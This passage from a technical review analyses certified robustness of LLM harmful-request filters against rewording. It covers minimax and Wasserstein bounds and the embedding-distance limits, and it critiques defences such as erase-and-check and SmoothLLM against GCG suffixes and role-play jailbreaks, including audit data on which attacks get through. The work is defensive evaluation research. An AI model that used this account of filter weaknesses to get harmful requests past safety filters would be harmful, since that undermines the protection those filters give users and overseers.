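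A builder can reduce it by taking the minimum of the whole weighted score, so that one rewording has to supply all the feature values. For any weights μ and any q in Q,

error under q ≤ 1 − E[ min Φ(X′, Y)ᵀμ ] + φ(μ),

where the minimum is over the texts X′ the attacker could send in place of X. The right-hand side is convex in μ, so training is still manageable in principle. For the two detectors, the bound falls from 12.5% to 6.25%, because the best rule tosses a coin when they disagree. Adding a third feature that records whether either detector flagged the request brings the bound to 0. The formulas for λ don't cover the minimum of a score whose weights come from the same data, so the builder would have to estimate that average again on fresh requests.

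The looseness could be severe in a filter with many features, because U_S adds up the worst shift in every feature even if no single rewording shifts more than a few.

### Features that rewording barely moves

The ranges are narrower if the features change little under rewording. If every text in S(x) has the same features, then τ_low equals τ_high, U_S shrinks to the ordinary set U, and the bound covers rewording without becoming looser.

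*Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) does something similar for typos. The attacker can change each word by one edit. Before classification, an encoding replaces each word with a code that it shares with easily confused words. For example, "at" and "aunt" can both turn into "aut", so giving them the same code stops that typo from changing the encoded text. The classifier uses only the codes, and each sentence has few possible encodings, so the researchers can check all of them.

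Grouping every pair of words that share a typo creates long chains, so "at" and "about" get the same code even though they share no typo. An encoding that gave every sentence the same code would be perfectly stable, but a classifier could not use it to tell sentences apart. A second version of the encoding splits the long chains, which keeps more information but gives slightly less protection.

The best system combined an encoding with BERT and classified an average of 71.3% of examples correctly across six language tasks. An example counted as correct only if the system classified it correctly under every permitted set of typos. A version of BERT with a typo corrector scored 35.3% against a simple attack, and its accuracy against all permitted typos could be no higher. Paraphrases would be much harder to group than typos, because they can change every word and the order of the sentences.

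The flag example shows that a more stable feature may have a worse bound on ordinary traffic. Suppose another detector agrees with the label only 90% of the time in each class, but no rewording changes its output. On its own, it gives a bound of (1 − 0.80 + 0.027)/2, or 11.4%, with or without an attack. The original flag's bound is 4.4% for ordinary traffic and 15.4% under attack. If the builder supplies both features and trains with U_S, training puts all the weight on the steadier detector, and the bound is 11.5% because λ is slightly larger with two features.

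That choice would often raise average error. The steadier detector is wrong on 10% of all requests, while the original flag's error would reach 10% only if about 64% of harmful requests came from attackers who always found a rewording that escapes it when one existed. A builder who cares mainly about determined attackers might still prefer the steadier detector, because its miss rate never exceeds 10%.

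A filter's flip rate can fall without its labels becoming steadier. Pinneri and Louizos report that temperature scaling cut ShieldGemma's flip rate among ambiguous answers from 50% to 3%. Temperature scaling adjusts a model's confidence without moving its decision threshold, so it can't change any answer's label. The drop must come from a change in which answers count as ambiguous.

### Counting escapes directly

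For a finished filter, the builder can avoid uncertainty sets by taking fresh harmful requests and checking, for each request x, whether the filter passes any text in S(x). An attacker can get a request through a deterministic filter only if such a text exists, so the share of requests that have one is the highest miss rate any attacker in Q can cause. The Clopper–Pearson limit uses the number of such requests in the sample to give an upper bound on that rate at a chosen confidence level.

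Several theoretical papers prove the general principle. *Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning* (2018) shows that replacing every input with its worst permitted alternative gives the same error as one shifted distribution, which depends on the classifier. *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) proves that the average worst-case loss equals the largest loss over a matching set of distributions. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) gives conditions under which such definitions of worst-case error agree for the 0-1 error. Those conditions matter for continuous inputs such as images, but a filter with a length limit can receive only finitely many texts, so a worst replacement always exists.

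In the flag example, the count of harmful requests with an escaping version would be 1,250 out of 5,000. Adding the 150 false alarms gives 1,400 possible errors in 10,000 requests.

| | 0-1 error | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Worst attacker, measured on the sample | 14.0% | 25.0% |
| 95% limit from direct counting | 14.6% | 26.0% |
| 95% limit from the minimax method with U_S | 15.4% | 26.9% |

The two methods are close here because there is only one feature. For the pair of detectors, the count of escaping versions would be zero. With 5,000 harmful requests, the limit on misses would be 0.06%, whereas the minimax bound on the error was 12.5%.

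Direct counting also covers repeated tries within S(x), because a request already counts as a miss if any version gets through. This holds only if the filter is deterministic.

The flip rate that Pinneri and Louizos use is a count of this kind, but it covers only the paraphrases that a language model wrote. Jones and colleagues point out that an incomplete search can make a classifier look more robust than it is.

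### What the minimax method still adds

Counting escapes can evaluate a filter but doesn't produce one. Minimax training with U_S does, and it uses the ranges to determine which features the filter relies on, as when it moved all the weight to the steadier detector. A builder could train the filter this way, then count escapes on fresh requests to get a tighter certificate.

If the limits that define U_S hold, Theorem 5 in *Minimax risk classifiers with 0-1 loss* also gives valid bounds for any number of filters at once. Direct counting has to divide δ among the filters being compared, but this loosens its bound only slightly. Comparing 20 filters, each with 25% escapes, would raise the counting limit from 26.0% to about 26.7%.

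A more important difference is that U_S covers changes other than rewording. The count applies to rewordings of requests from the same source as the sample. The minimax bound also holds if people start making different requests, provided the feature averages stay within their limits. With a single feature, this adds almost nothing, because assuming that the flag is right at least 84.6% of the time is the same as assuming the 15.4% bound. With many features, the wider coverage could be useful, but the ranges are also likely to be looser.

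Both methods need S(x), or at least a set that contains it. Suppose a paraphrasing program finds rephrasings that escape the filter for 15% of harmful requests, when 25% actually have one. The builder would calculate a lower mean of 0.82 and a minimax bound of 10.4%, but an attacker could cause an error of 14%. Direct counting would give a limit of about 16% on misses, but the attacker could reach 25%. More labelled requests would not help, because the error comes from the program's incomplete search for rephrasings.

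Using a set larger than S(x) is safe but raises the bound on misses. If the builder assumed that every harmful request had some version that escaped the flag, the bound would be 100%. A useful certificate therefore needs a set that includes every rewording an attacker might use and excludes most other texts. It is unclear whether anyone can specify such a set for ordinary language.

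## Would a set drawn by distance fit rephrasing better?

A set defined by feature averages can include distributions that no rewording attacker could produce, because nothing links the new texts to the original requests. A Wasserstein ball adds this link by limiting how far the requests can move. It contains every distribution that can be produced by replacing requests with other texts, without changing their labels, as long as the average distance between the original and the replacement is at most ε. A filter's builder could measure this distance between the texts' embeddings.

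### Average budgets and per-request limits

Let d be the distance from a request to the nearest text that the filter would get wrong if the text had the request's label. If the filter already gets the request wrong, d is 0. Suppose an attack moves the request a distance c, and let e be 1 if the filter then makes an error and 0 if it doesn't. An error requires c to be at least d, so for any positive number t,

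e ≤ tc + max{0, 1 − td}.

Averaging over all requests gives

worst-case error ≤ εt + E[max{0, 1 − td}].

Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2020), in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, use a theorem by Blanchet and Murthy to show that the minimum of the right-hand side over t equals the worst-case 0-1 error. For a finite sample, they also describe the worst attack, which moves the requests closest to being misclassified first and continues until the budget runs out.

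Suppose four equally common requests lie 0.2, 0.5, 1.0 and 2.0 from the nearest error, and the average budget is 0.25. The table compares this budget with a rule that no request may move more than 0.25.

| Distance to an error | Traffic moved, average budget | Budget used | Traffic moved, per-request limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 25% | 0.050 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.125 | 0% |
| 1.0 | 7.5% | 0.075 | 0% |
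| 2.0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 57.5% | 0.250 | 25% |

The formula gives the same 57.5% at t = 1, where it equals 0.25 + (0.8 + 0.5)/4.

An average budget lets the attacker move some requests far by moving others only a little. Here the attacker moves part of the third request's traffic a distance of 1.0, four times the average. But whether a text means the same as a request doesn't depend on how the attacker worded other requests. The rephrasing set S(x) limits each request separately, so the per-request limit fits rephrasing better.

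The two versions belong to the family of Wasserstein balls. A ball of order p limits the average of the pth power of the distances to at most ε^p. Order 1 is the average budget, and infinite order is essentially the per-request limit, as *Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) shows. With the same ε, a higher order gives a smaller ball. In the example, order 2 gives a worst-case error of 46%.

Chu also shows that, for the 0-1 error, the per-request version matches pointwise robustness, the share of sampled requests that have an error within distance ε. This is the previous section's direct count of escapes, with a ball in place of S(x). If every rewording lies within ε of its original, the per-request set around the true distribution contains every attack distribution in Q.

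The per-request limit can also fix the earlier problem with two detectors that no single rewording could fool together. Suppose both detectors flag every original harmful request, and we measure distance by the number of detectors whose output changes. Each rewording is at most 1 from its original, because it can fool only one detector. A filter that blocks whatever either detector flags misses a request only when both outputs change, which is a distance of 2. A per-request limit of 1 therefore gives a worst-case error of zero, compared with 12.5% for the set drawn by averages.

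An average budget gives 6.25% in this case. The attacker can move a quarter of the harmful requests a distance of 1, which averages 0.125 over balanced traffic. The same budget would also allow moving 6.25% of the traffic a distance of 2.

However, an average budget can still cover an attack when the builder underestimates how far rewording can move a few requests. If 95% of requests move 0.2 and the other 5% move 1.0, the average is 0.24. An average budget of 0.25 covers this attack, but a per-request limit of 0.25 doesn't.

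### Why surrogate losses can miss the worst case

Training against a Wasserstein ball is harder than training a minimax risk classifier. Even for linear rules, Ho-Nguyen and Wright arrive at a non-convex problem, so an algorithm could stop at a solution that isn't the best. Standard methods still appeared to find the best solution in their experiments, and Ho-Nguyen and Wright prove that the problem has no other stationary points for one class of symmetric distributions.

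Adversarial training of neural networks commonly minimizes a surrogate loss, such as cross-entropy, instead of the 0-1 error. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, show that minimizing the worst-case surrogate loss can favour a classifier with a higher worst-case 0-1 error. A loss always ranks classifiers in the same order as the worst-case 0-1 error only if it is a positive multiple of the 0-1 error plus a constant for each label. For cross-entropy and several other common losses, a classifier with a worst-case error close to 100% can have a lower worst-case loss than one with no errors.

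In an invented example, filter A gives the correct label a probability of 51% on every request, so it is always right, and its cross-entropy is 0.67. Filter B gives the correct label 49% on nine requests out of ten and 99% on the tenth, so it is wrong 90% of the time, but its cross-entropy is only 0.64. If no permitted move changes these probabilities, these are also the worst-case values, and a builder who compared losses would choose filter B.

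Le and colleagues also developed attacks that directly target the 0-1 error. For each image, the search follows the direction that most favours a rival label until the classifier makes a mistake, then moves back to find a mistake closer to the original. A second step allocates the budget among the mistakes the search found. They tested 18 image classifiers on three datasets. The table shows the highest error that any tested attack found for one model per dataset, with the same ε across each row.

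| Dataset | No attack | Limit on each image | Order 2 | Average budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 15% | 44% | 75% | 87% |
| CIFAR-100 | 35% | 72% | 96% | 100% |
| ImageNet | 47% | 75% | 97% | 100% |

On the CIFAR-10 model at order 2, an existing attack that moved each image to a single point produced 53% error. Using that attack to find candidate points, then refining them and optimizing the allocation, raised the error to 69%. The new search raised it to 75%. Under the attacks, two trained CIFAR-10 models also ranked in opposite orders depending on whether they were compared by cross-entropy or 0-1 error.

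These figures are only lower bounds on the worst-case error, so they can't certify a classifier, but they show how pessimistic an average budget can be. Two models reached 100% error under the average budget but still classified about a quarter of images correctly under the per-image attacks.

A certificate needs a distance that is provably no greater than d. For a linear rule on embeddings, d is the margin of the correct label divided by the size of the weights. For a neural network, d can be hard to compute. A builder could instead prove that the network's margin changes by at most L per unit of distance and use margin/L as a lower limit on d, but Chu notes that such global limits are often conservative. Nobody appears to have published a Wasserstein certificate for a harmful-request filter.

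### Dimension and sample size

If the builder wants a ball around the labelled sample to contain the true distribution, the radius needed shrinks roughly as n^(−1/D), where n is the number of requests and D is the number of dimensions. Chu gives this rate for the transport budget. With 768-number embeddings, going from 100 requests to 1,000,000 would shrink the radius by only about 1.2%. For a set drawn by averages, the same increase would shrink λ by a factor of 100.

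Real embeddings may vary in far fewer directions. If they effectively had 20 dimensions, the same increase in data would shrink the radius by about 37%. The radius would still shrink far more slowly than λ.

This disadvantage disappears when the builder certifies a finished filter on fresh requests. The formula for the worst-case error contains only an average of numbers between 0 and 1. If the builder fixes t before seeing those requests, Hoeffding's inequality says that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

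worst-case error ≤ εt + (sample average of max{0, 1 − td}) + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

With 10,000 requests and δ = 0.05, the last term is 1.2 percentage points, regardless of dimension. The ball is now centered on the true distribution, so ε only has to cover rewording. For a per-request limit, the builder can count the sampled requests with d at most ε and apply the Clopper–Pearson bound.

Sets drawn by averages still have an advantage in training. Their bound holds for the trained rule without a second sample, provided the builder chose the features in advance and computed φ over all the texts an attacker could send.

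### Choosing the radius

Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026), in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, review several ways to choose the size of an uncertainty set. The builder can make the set large enough to contain the true distribution with, say, 95% probability, or large enough for the worst-case loss to bound the loss on new data. The builder can also use cross-validation to find the size that performs best on held-out data. Gotoh and colleagues object that a conventional confidence level has no necessary connection with good performance, and that cross-validation measures only expected loss, not sensitivity to a wrong model. They suggest plotting expected loss against sensitivity and choosing a compromise.

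None of these methods determines how far an attacker can reword a request. Held-out requests from ordinary traffic may contain no attacks, so cross-validation could select a radius close to zero. To cover rewording, the per-request limit must be at least the largest distance between a request x and any text in S(x). The builder therefore has to search S(x), as with the feature ranges in U_S, and an incomplete search would again make the certificate too optimistic.

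A single radius also loses information that the ranges keep. Suppose rewording can change each of the 768 numbers in an embedding by at most 0.02. The feature ranges would record that limit for each number. A ball that covers all these changes needs a radius of 0.02 × √768, or about 0.55, so it also allows one number to change by 0.55 while the others stay fixed. If the filter relied heavily on that number, using the ball would greatly overstate the danger.

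Instead of choosing a radius, the builder could report the one at which the worst-case error reaches some target. In the four-request example, the error reaches 50% at an average budget of 0.175. This radius is useful for comparing filters that use the same embedding, but an operator still has to know how far real rewordings move requests in that embedding.

In practice, a similarity threshold often serves as the radius. To build a set of harmless prompts and their paraphrases, *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) accepted a paraphrase as having the same intent if its embedding had a cosine similarity of at least 0.60 to the original. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. For vectors of length 1,

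distance = √(2 − 2 × cosine similarity),

so a threshold of 0.60 corresponds to a radius of 0.89. Vectors at right angles are only 1.41 apart. A threshold like this may be adequate for collecting examples, but a certificate would need evidence that no rewording lies beyond it.

### Does distance track meaning?

*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) tested whether embedding distance can tell a small edit that reverses a text's meaning from a faithful paraphrase. The audit included a check used in production that is meant to flag rewritten instructions whose meaning has changed. The check flagged none of 56 edits that changed the meaning, including one that changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug", with a cosine similarity of 0.96.

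A different threshold would not have fixed the check. The altered instructions had similarities to their originals of 0.832 to 0.9997 (distances of 0.58 to 0.02), and 15 faithful rewrites had similarities of 0.869 to 0.993 (distances of 0.51 to 0.12). Even a threshold tuned on the test data would have had a balanced accuracy of at most 58%, where guessing gives 50%.

This overlap matters because a request moved within a Wasserstein ball keeps its original label. Suppose a harmful request has a faithful rewording at distance 0.51 and a harmless near-opposite at distance 0.28. A per-request limit that covers the rewording also covers the harmless text, which keeps the harmful label, so a filter that correctly passes it appears to miss an attack. If every harmful request had such a neighbour, even a perfect filter would have a worst-case miss rate of 100%. Training against the ball would push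 the filter to block harmless texts.

Embeddings do contain some information about meaning. In all 180 of Frias's first comparisons, reversing a statement moved its embedding less than restating it did. But the reversals kept most of the original words, while the restatements kept few. Once Frias matched the pairs for shared words, reversals moved the embedding further than restatements did in 29 of 36 comparisons. The two best of nine encoder configurations separated reversals from paraphrases with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.90.

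An attacker has no reason to keep the number of shared words constant, so the unmatched comparison is more relevant to rewording. Frias tested only ten pairs in each category, and none of the tests involved harmful requests, so the exact rates could be quite different for a filter.

The length of a request may matter too. Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, compared edits that preserve a text's meaning with edits that change it. The largest shift from a meaning-preserving edit was smaller than the smallest shift from a meaning-changing edit for only 20–30% of short adversarial queries, but for 98–100% of long paragraphs. A radius could separate the two kinds of edit only where this holds, so short requests look especially difficult.

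Koomullil's result covers only a chosen set of edits, though, and length doesn't guarantee separation. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" in a sentence of about 50 words gave a similarity of 0.96 to the original, while negating the sentence gave 0.98.

Results on embedding-based safety classifiers suggest that similar problems affect harmful requests. In the filter described in *Reflex-Guard* (2026), meaningless adversarial suffixes have little effect on the embedding, but a research or educational framing moves a harmful request into the region between the harmful and benign clusters. *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* (2026) tested model responses and found that closeness to the average safe response was a weak or even reversed indicator of safety with all four encoders.

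### Drawing the set around actual rewordings

*NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "embedding gap" for the mismatch between regions of embedding space and the meanings of sentences. Small balls around sentences are easier to verify but contain few other real sentences, so verifying them shows little about new wordings. Larger balls cover more wordings but are harder to verify and may also include sentences with a different meaning.

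Their alternative is to generate rewordings of a sentence, embed them and draw a box around the results, rotated to fit more closely. These boxes were easier to verify than balls and covered unseen rewordings better, partly because of their size and partly because of their shape. They resemble the feature ranges in U_S, except that each sentence has its own box, whereas U_S averages the ranges over all requests. The boxes also include any mistakes made by the program that writes the rewordings. For example, a language model rephrased a question asking a chatbot whether it is human as one asking only whether the chatbot enjoys having a conversation with someone.

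A better distance could make the ball fit rephrasing. If it placed every text in S(x) within r of x and every other text further away, a per-request limit of r would allow exactly the attacks in Q. Building such a distance would require a reliable test of whether two texts mean the same thing.

Frias tried three simple repairs, and none worked on separately written texts. Switching to the encoder that did best in the audit gave a balanced accuracy of 43%. A rule that also used the share of common words scored 75% on the first set of texts but 53% on the second. A model trained to predict whether one sentence follows from another had an AUROC of 0.83 on the first set and 0.53, close to chance, on the second.

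## What have existing certificates for harmful-request filters shown?

Researchers have built certificates for harmful-request filters and related defences, but not with the minimax method. Because S(x) is hard to specify, each certificate covers a set that is easier to define, such as versions of a request with extra text added, a few words changed, or the embedding shifted slightly.

### Extra text added to a request

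Some attacks leave the harmful request unchanged and add text that confuses the model. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an automated attack from 2023, searches for a string of apparent gibberish to add to the end of the request. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* presents a defence called erase-and-check, which works on tokens, the words and parts of words that a language model processes.

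In its simplest version, erase-and-check runs an existing filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on until it has erased d tokens. It blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of these versions. Suppose an attacker adds at most d tokens to the end of a harmful request. One of the shortened versions is then the original request, so if the filter flags the original, erase-and-check blocks the attack. For any distribution of harmful requests, it follows that

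detection rate of erase-and-check under attack ≥ detection rate of the filter on the original requests.

The builder can therefore find the certified rate by testing the filter on ordinary harmful requests, without generating any attacks. With Meta's language model Llama 2 as the filter, the rate was 92% on the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a public test set. With DistilBERT, a much smaller model that the researchers trained for the task, the rate was 100% on 120 held-out requests from the same set. Given no misses in 120 requests, the Clopper–Pearson upper limit on the miss rate is 2.5% at 95% confidence.

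This counts escapes directly, without a search, because a request can escape only if the filter already misses the original. A minimax risk classifier could also use the output of erase-and-check as a feature. Adding up to d tokens to a harmful request can't lower that feature below the filter's value on the original, so the builder could calculate the lower mean for U_S from the original requests alone.

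The method works because attackers want harmful requests to look benign and have little reason to make benign ones look harmful. One flagged version is therefore enough to block a prompt. The paper proves that if the decision depended on a majority vote over the same versions, no certificate could cover an added string longer than d/2 tokens.

Checking shortened versions of each request causes more false alarms and takes more computation. Each version gives the filter another chance to flag a benign request by mistake. If it wrongly flagged 2% of versions independently, checking 21 versions would block 35% of benign requests. The measured rates were much lower, about 3% with Llama 2 and 2% with DistilBERT. However, ChatGPT wrote the benign requests, on subjects such as solar energy and Halloween traditions, so the test provides little evidence about benign requests that sound dangerous.

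The researchers also covered attackers who insert one block of tokens anywhere in a request or scatter single tokens through it. The certified detection rates stay at 92% and 100%, but the number of versions to check grows quickly. For a block of up to 30 tokens, DistilBERT took 0.3 seconds per prompt and passed 98.3% of benign prompts. For six scattered tokens, it took 28 seconds per prompt on benign prompts averaging only 14 tokens. With six scattered tokens, a 100-token prompt would have about 1.3 billion versions to check.

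Faster variants that check only some of the shortened versions of a request have no certificate but did well in tests. DistilBERT alone missed every harmful request once GCG had added 12 tokens. Checking a random 30% of the shortened versions caught more than 90% of harmful requests with up to 20 added tokens.

None of these certificates covers rewording, because each requires the prompt to contain the original request word for word. If the attacker changes one word of the request, no shortened version of the prompt matches the original. The filter may still recognize the new wording, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The paper leaves attacks that change the harmful request itself for future work.

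### A few changed characters or words

Another group of defences uses randomness to disrupt the attacker's changes. *SmoothLLM* (2023) makes several copies of a prompt, changes some characters at random in each, and has the language model answer them all. It then returns an answer that agrees with the majority on whether the attack worked. SmoothLLM protects the model's answers and doesn't label requests, but its certificate is a forerunner of several for filters that do.

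The certificate assumes that the added string is k-unstable, meaning that the attack fails whenever at least k of the string's characters change. The probability that a random copy has at least k of these characters changed is easy to calculate, and the binomial formula then gives the probability that most copies are safe.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, found that real attacks don't meet the condition. They attacked two language models with 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 and Vicuna, and measured how often the attack still worked after k characters had changed. For GCG on Llama 2 with random replacements, the success rate was roughly

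0.292 × e^(−0.376k) + 0.013.

It therefore falls gradually and levels off at about 1.3%. Their replacement condition allows a success rate of up to ε after k or more changes.

In the worked example, a 240-character prompt ends in a 100-character attack string, and 24 characters change in each copy. With k set to 6 and ε to 5%, each copy has at least about a 93% probability of stopping the attack. With ten copies, the formula gives a probability above 99.9%.

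That figure depends on every attack having about the same chance of surviving the changes. If instead 5% of attacks survived any random changes and the other 95% never did, the average success rate would still be 5%, but the attacks in that 5% would get through however many copies the defence made. A reworded request could easily be one of them, since people and language models can usually read a sentence with a few typos.

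Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, hide tokens at random instead. A language model sees many copies of a request, each with different tokens hidden, and the majority decides whether to refuse. If an attacker has replaced r tokens, a copy is unaffected whenever all r are hidden. Let ρ be the probability of that. The attack can switch at most a share 1 − ρ of the votes, so the majority still refuses if

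(share refusing) − (share complying) > 2(1 − ρ).

The paper's proof derives this condition, but its theorem and algorithm use 1 − 2ρ on the right-hand side, which is much easier to satisfy. The mistake undermines the main result, that 73.5% of harmful prompts have a certificate against five replaced tokens. The recommended setting keeps 70% of the tokens, so it hides even a single replaced token only 30% of the time. The correct condition would then require a lead of 140 percentage points, which is impossible, so this setting cannot certify any prompt.

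To certify a request against one replaced token, the method has to hide more than half of the request, and for five replaced tokens it has to hide about 87%. When it hid 90%, the model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 68% to 34%. Hiding tokens only from a separate filter would avoid this drop, because the model could still read the full request. But AdvBench requests average 16 tokens, so to certify against five replacements, the filter would have to recognize harmful requests from about two tokens.

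Other certificates use Levenshtein distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. *CERT-ED* (2024) deletes parts of the text at random and proves that, for a given number of edits, the hardest attack to cover consists entirely of substitutions. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) limits how far each edit can move the score of a convolutional classifier, a fairly simple kind of neural network, so a single run shows how many edits a text can withstand. When the classifier sorted news articles by topic, its verified accuracy was 38.8% for one edit and 13.9% for two.

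A rewording usually takes far more than two edits. Certificates for word substitution, such as the one from Jia and colleagues, cover many changes at once but need a list of permitted replacements. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) points out that most of these methods assume the builder knows the attacker's synonyms. But an attacker can use a word that isn't on the list or restructure the sentence.

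### An audit with meaning-level attacks

In *Breaking the Assumptions* (August 2026), Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy tested what happens when attacks fall outside these sets. They collected 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources. Many of the prompts wrap the harmful request in a role-play or hypothetical scenario, so they read as fluent text, with no gibberish to remove. They tested six defences on six language models with downloadable weights and 14 to 35 billion parameters, producing 13,800 records.

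Erase-and-check accounted for 1,800 of the records. It erased up to 10%, 30% or 50% of each prompt from the end (about 40, 118 or 198 tokens on average). The attack success rate was 13.16% at all three depths, compared with 13.33% without a defence. In every record, the shortened versions were either all safe or all unsafe, so erasing more text never exposed a harmful request that erasing less had missed.

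Pratap and colleagues had predicted both results from the theorem, which applies only when erasing a short ending leaves a harmful request that the filter can recognize. In these prompts the harmful intent runs through the whole text, so the theorem, though still correct, doesn't apply to them.

The averages conceal differences between the models. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

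| Model | No defence | Erase-and-check | SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.1 | 56% | 43% | 49% |
| Phi-4 | 24% | 20% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 11% | 4% |
| Gemma 4 | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mean | 13.3% | 13.2% | 15.2% |

Without a defence, four of the models refused every request, so only Granite and Phi-4 could show an improvement. With erase-and-check, successful attacks on those two fell from 80 to 63 out of 200, which could be chance. On the other four, successes rose from 0 to 16 out of 400. Erase-and-check only blocks prompts and can't make a model answer something it would have refused, so the increase must come from random variation between runs or from how the audit implemented the method. The constant rate across depths is therefore better evidence about the theorem than the comparison with no defence.

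The rise for Phi-4 under SmoothLLM, from 24% to 38%, is the largest on these prompts under any of the defences. Pratap and colleagues suggest that random typos make the model less likely to refuse without changing the request's meaning. The increase has a p-value of about 0.03, but the audit made 30 such comparisons without correcting for their number, and one or two would probably reach that level by chance.

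A broader form of erase-and-check, which runs the filter on every continuous passage, could handle some of these prompts. It would find a harmful request that appears word for word in a long story. A 400-token prompt would need about 80,000 runs of the filter, each with a chance of a false alarm. The method still wouldn't help when the attacker has reworded the request or spread it across the story.

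The attackers in the audit used prompts that were already public, without knowing which defence was in place or tailoring their prompts to it. The certificates' conditions therefore failed against ordinary jailbreaks, and an attacker who studied the defence might have had more success.

### Small shifts in a request's embeddings

A set defined in embedding space can include changes to every word at once, which might suit rewording better than a limit on edits. Thapliyal (2026), in *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models*, certifies a small text classifier over the set of all inputs in which each number in each token's embedding moves by at most δ.

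The classifier is a linear state-space model. It reads one token at a time and keeps a summary of the text so far in a hidden state, which it updates by the rule

new state = A × old state + B × token embedding.

A and B are matrices learned in training. The final score is a weighted sum of the state and the last embedding, and a positive score means toxic. To certify a toxic comment, Thapliyal calculates an interval for the state after each token and checks that the lowest possible final score is still positive.

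Let ‖A‖ be the largest sum of absolute values in any row of A, and define ‖B‖ in the same way. If r is the largest distance that any number in the state can move from its original value, then

new r ≤ ‖A‖ × old r + δ‖B‖.

When ‖A‖ is below 1 (the contraction condition), each step shrinks the old uncertainty before adding more, so r never exceeds δ‖B‖ / (1 − ‖A‖). Thapliyal encourages this by adding a penalty during training whenever ‖A‖ exceeds 1. ‖A‖ was 0.999 with the penalty and 1.091 without it. After 64 tokens, the limit on r is about 62 times δ‖B‖ with the penalty and 2,900 times δ‖B‖ without it.

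Thapliyal tested the method on online comments, using a toy classifier with 8 numbers in its state and 32 in each embedding. The table shows the share of correctly classified comments that received a certificate.

| Radius δ | All comments, with penalty | Toxic comments, with penalty | All comments, no penalty | Toxic comments, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 59.2% | 58.8% | 41.0% | 24.2% |
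| 0.0005 | 36.9% | 23.5% | 9.7% | 6.1% |
| 0.001 | 25.7% | 11.8% | 0.3% | 0% |
| 0.002 | 12.7% | 5.9% | 0% | 0% |

To relate these radii to real text, Thapliyal measured how far a word's embedding moves when someone drops a letter or substitutes a synonym. A radius of 0.0001 is well below the average distance for a typo. The closest synonyms are about 0.001 away, and only 11.8% of the toxic comments have a certificate at that radius. Most therefore have no guarantee against even a single synonym swap, let alone a full rewording.

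The percentages for toxic comments in the penalty column are consistent with a total of only 34 comments, so 11.8% would be four comments. They also leave out toxic comments the classifier already missed. The radii are only a rough guide, since they come from single words in the toy classifier's own vocabulary. They may also understate what the method could do against a single typo or synonym, because the certificate allows for all the words moving at once. A version that allowed for only one word moving could cover a larger distance.

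The main obstacle was that the classifier was rarely confident. Correctly classified toxic comments scored only 0.14 on average, while at a radius of 0.001 the score could typically move by 0.11 to 0.18. More training data or a better classifier could raise the certified share without changing the proof.

Thapliyal overstates the results by calling the intervals exact and the contraction condition necessary. The final score is a weighted sum of all the numbers in all the embeddings, so its exact minimum is the original score minus δ times the sum of the weights' absolute values. The step-by-step intervals can be wider because they allow every number in the state to reach its extreme at once. The exact formula also works when ‖A‖ is above 1, as long as the text has a fixed length. A certificate therefore doesn't require contraction, although contraction helps keep the score stable on long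 texts.

The proof covers only the toy classifier. The paper also presents a larger detector of harmful requests, with about 54,000 parameters, which takes token embeddings from the language model Mamba-130M as input. It detected 517 of the 520 AdvBench requests and 395 of 400 from another test set, HarmBench. The interval proof doesn't apply to this detector because it includes nonlinear steps, so these detection rates are ordinary test results. They don't carry over to attackers who adapt to the detector.

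A linear classifier on the average of the same embeddings did better, catching all 520 AdvBench requests and 398 of the HarmBench ones. It is also easier to certify than the larger detector, although Thapliyal argues that the larger one is still worthwhile because a linear classifier can't have a certificate. If every number in every embedding changes by at most δ, so does every number in the average, and the score can fall by at most δ times the sum of the weights' absolute values.

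### Regions of known toxic prompts

Kezins and colleagues use a similar formula but build the set from real toxic prompts. They run many of these prompts through a classifier and record the activations just before its last layer. They then draw a box around these activations and check whether the classifier flags every point in the box.

The last layer multiplies each activation xᵢ by a weight wᵢ, adds the results and a constant b, and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. A higher total always gives a higher score, so the lowest score in the box occurs at the lowest total. Each activation contributes separately to that total. If the box lets xᵢ range from lᵢ to uᵢ, the lowest total is

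Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b.

The lowest total in the box is at its worst corner. Suppose there are two activations, with weights 2 and −1 and no constant. The first ranges from 0.5 to 1 and the second from 0 to 0.4. The worst corner is (0.5, 0.4), where the total is 0.6 and the score is about 0.65. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier therefore flags every point in the box. The calculation takes one step per activation, so it is fast even for large models.

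The researchers trained three classifiers, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and built the regions from 10,000 prompts in ToxiGen, a dataset of toxic statements about groups of people. They tried both a single box rotated to fit the data closely and several smaller boxes around clusters of similar prompts. For all three classifiers, both approaches produced a counterexample, a point inside a box that the classifier would label benign.

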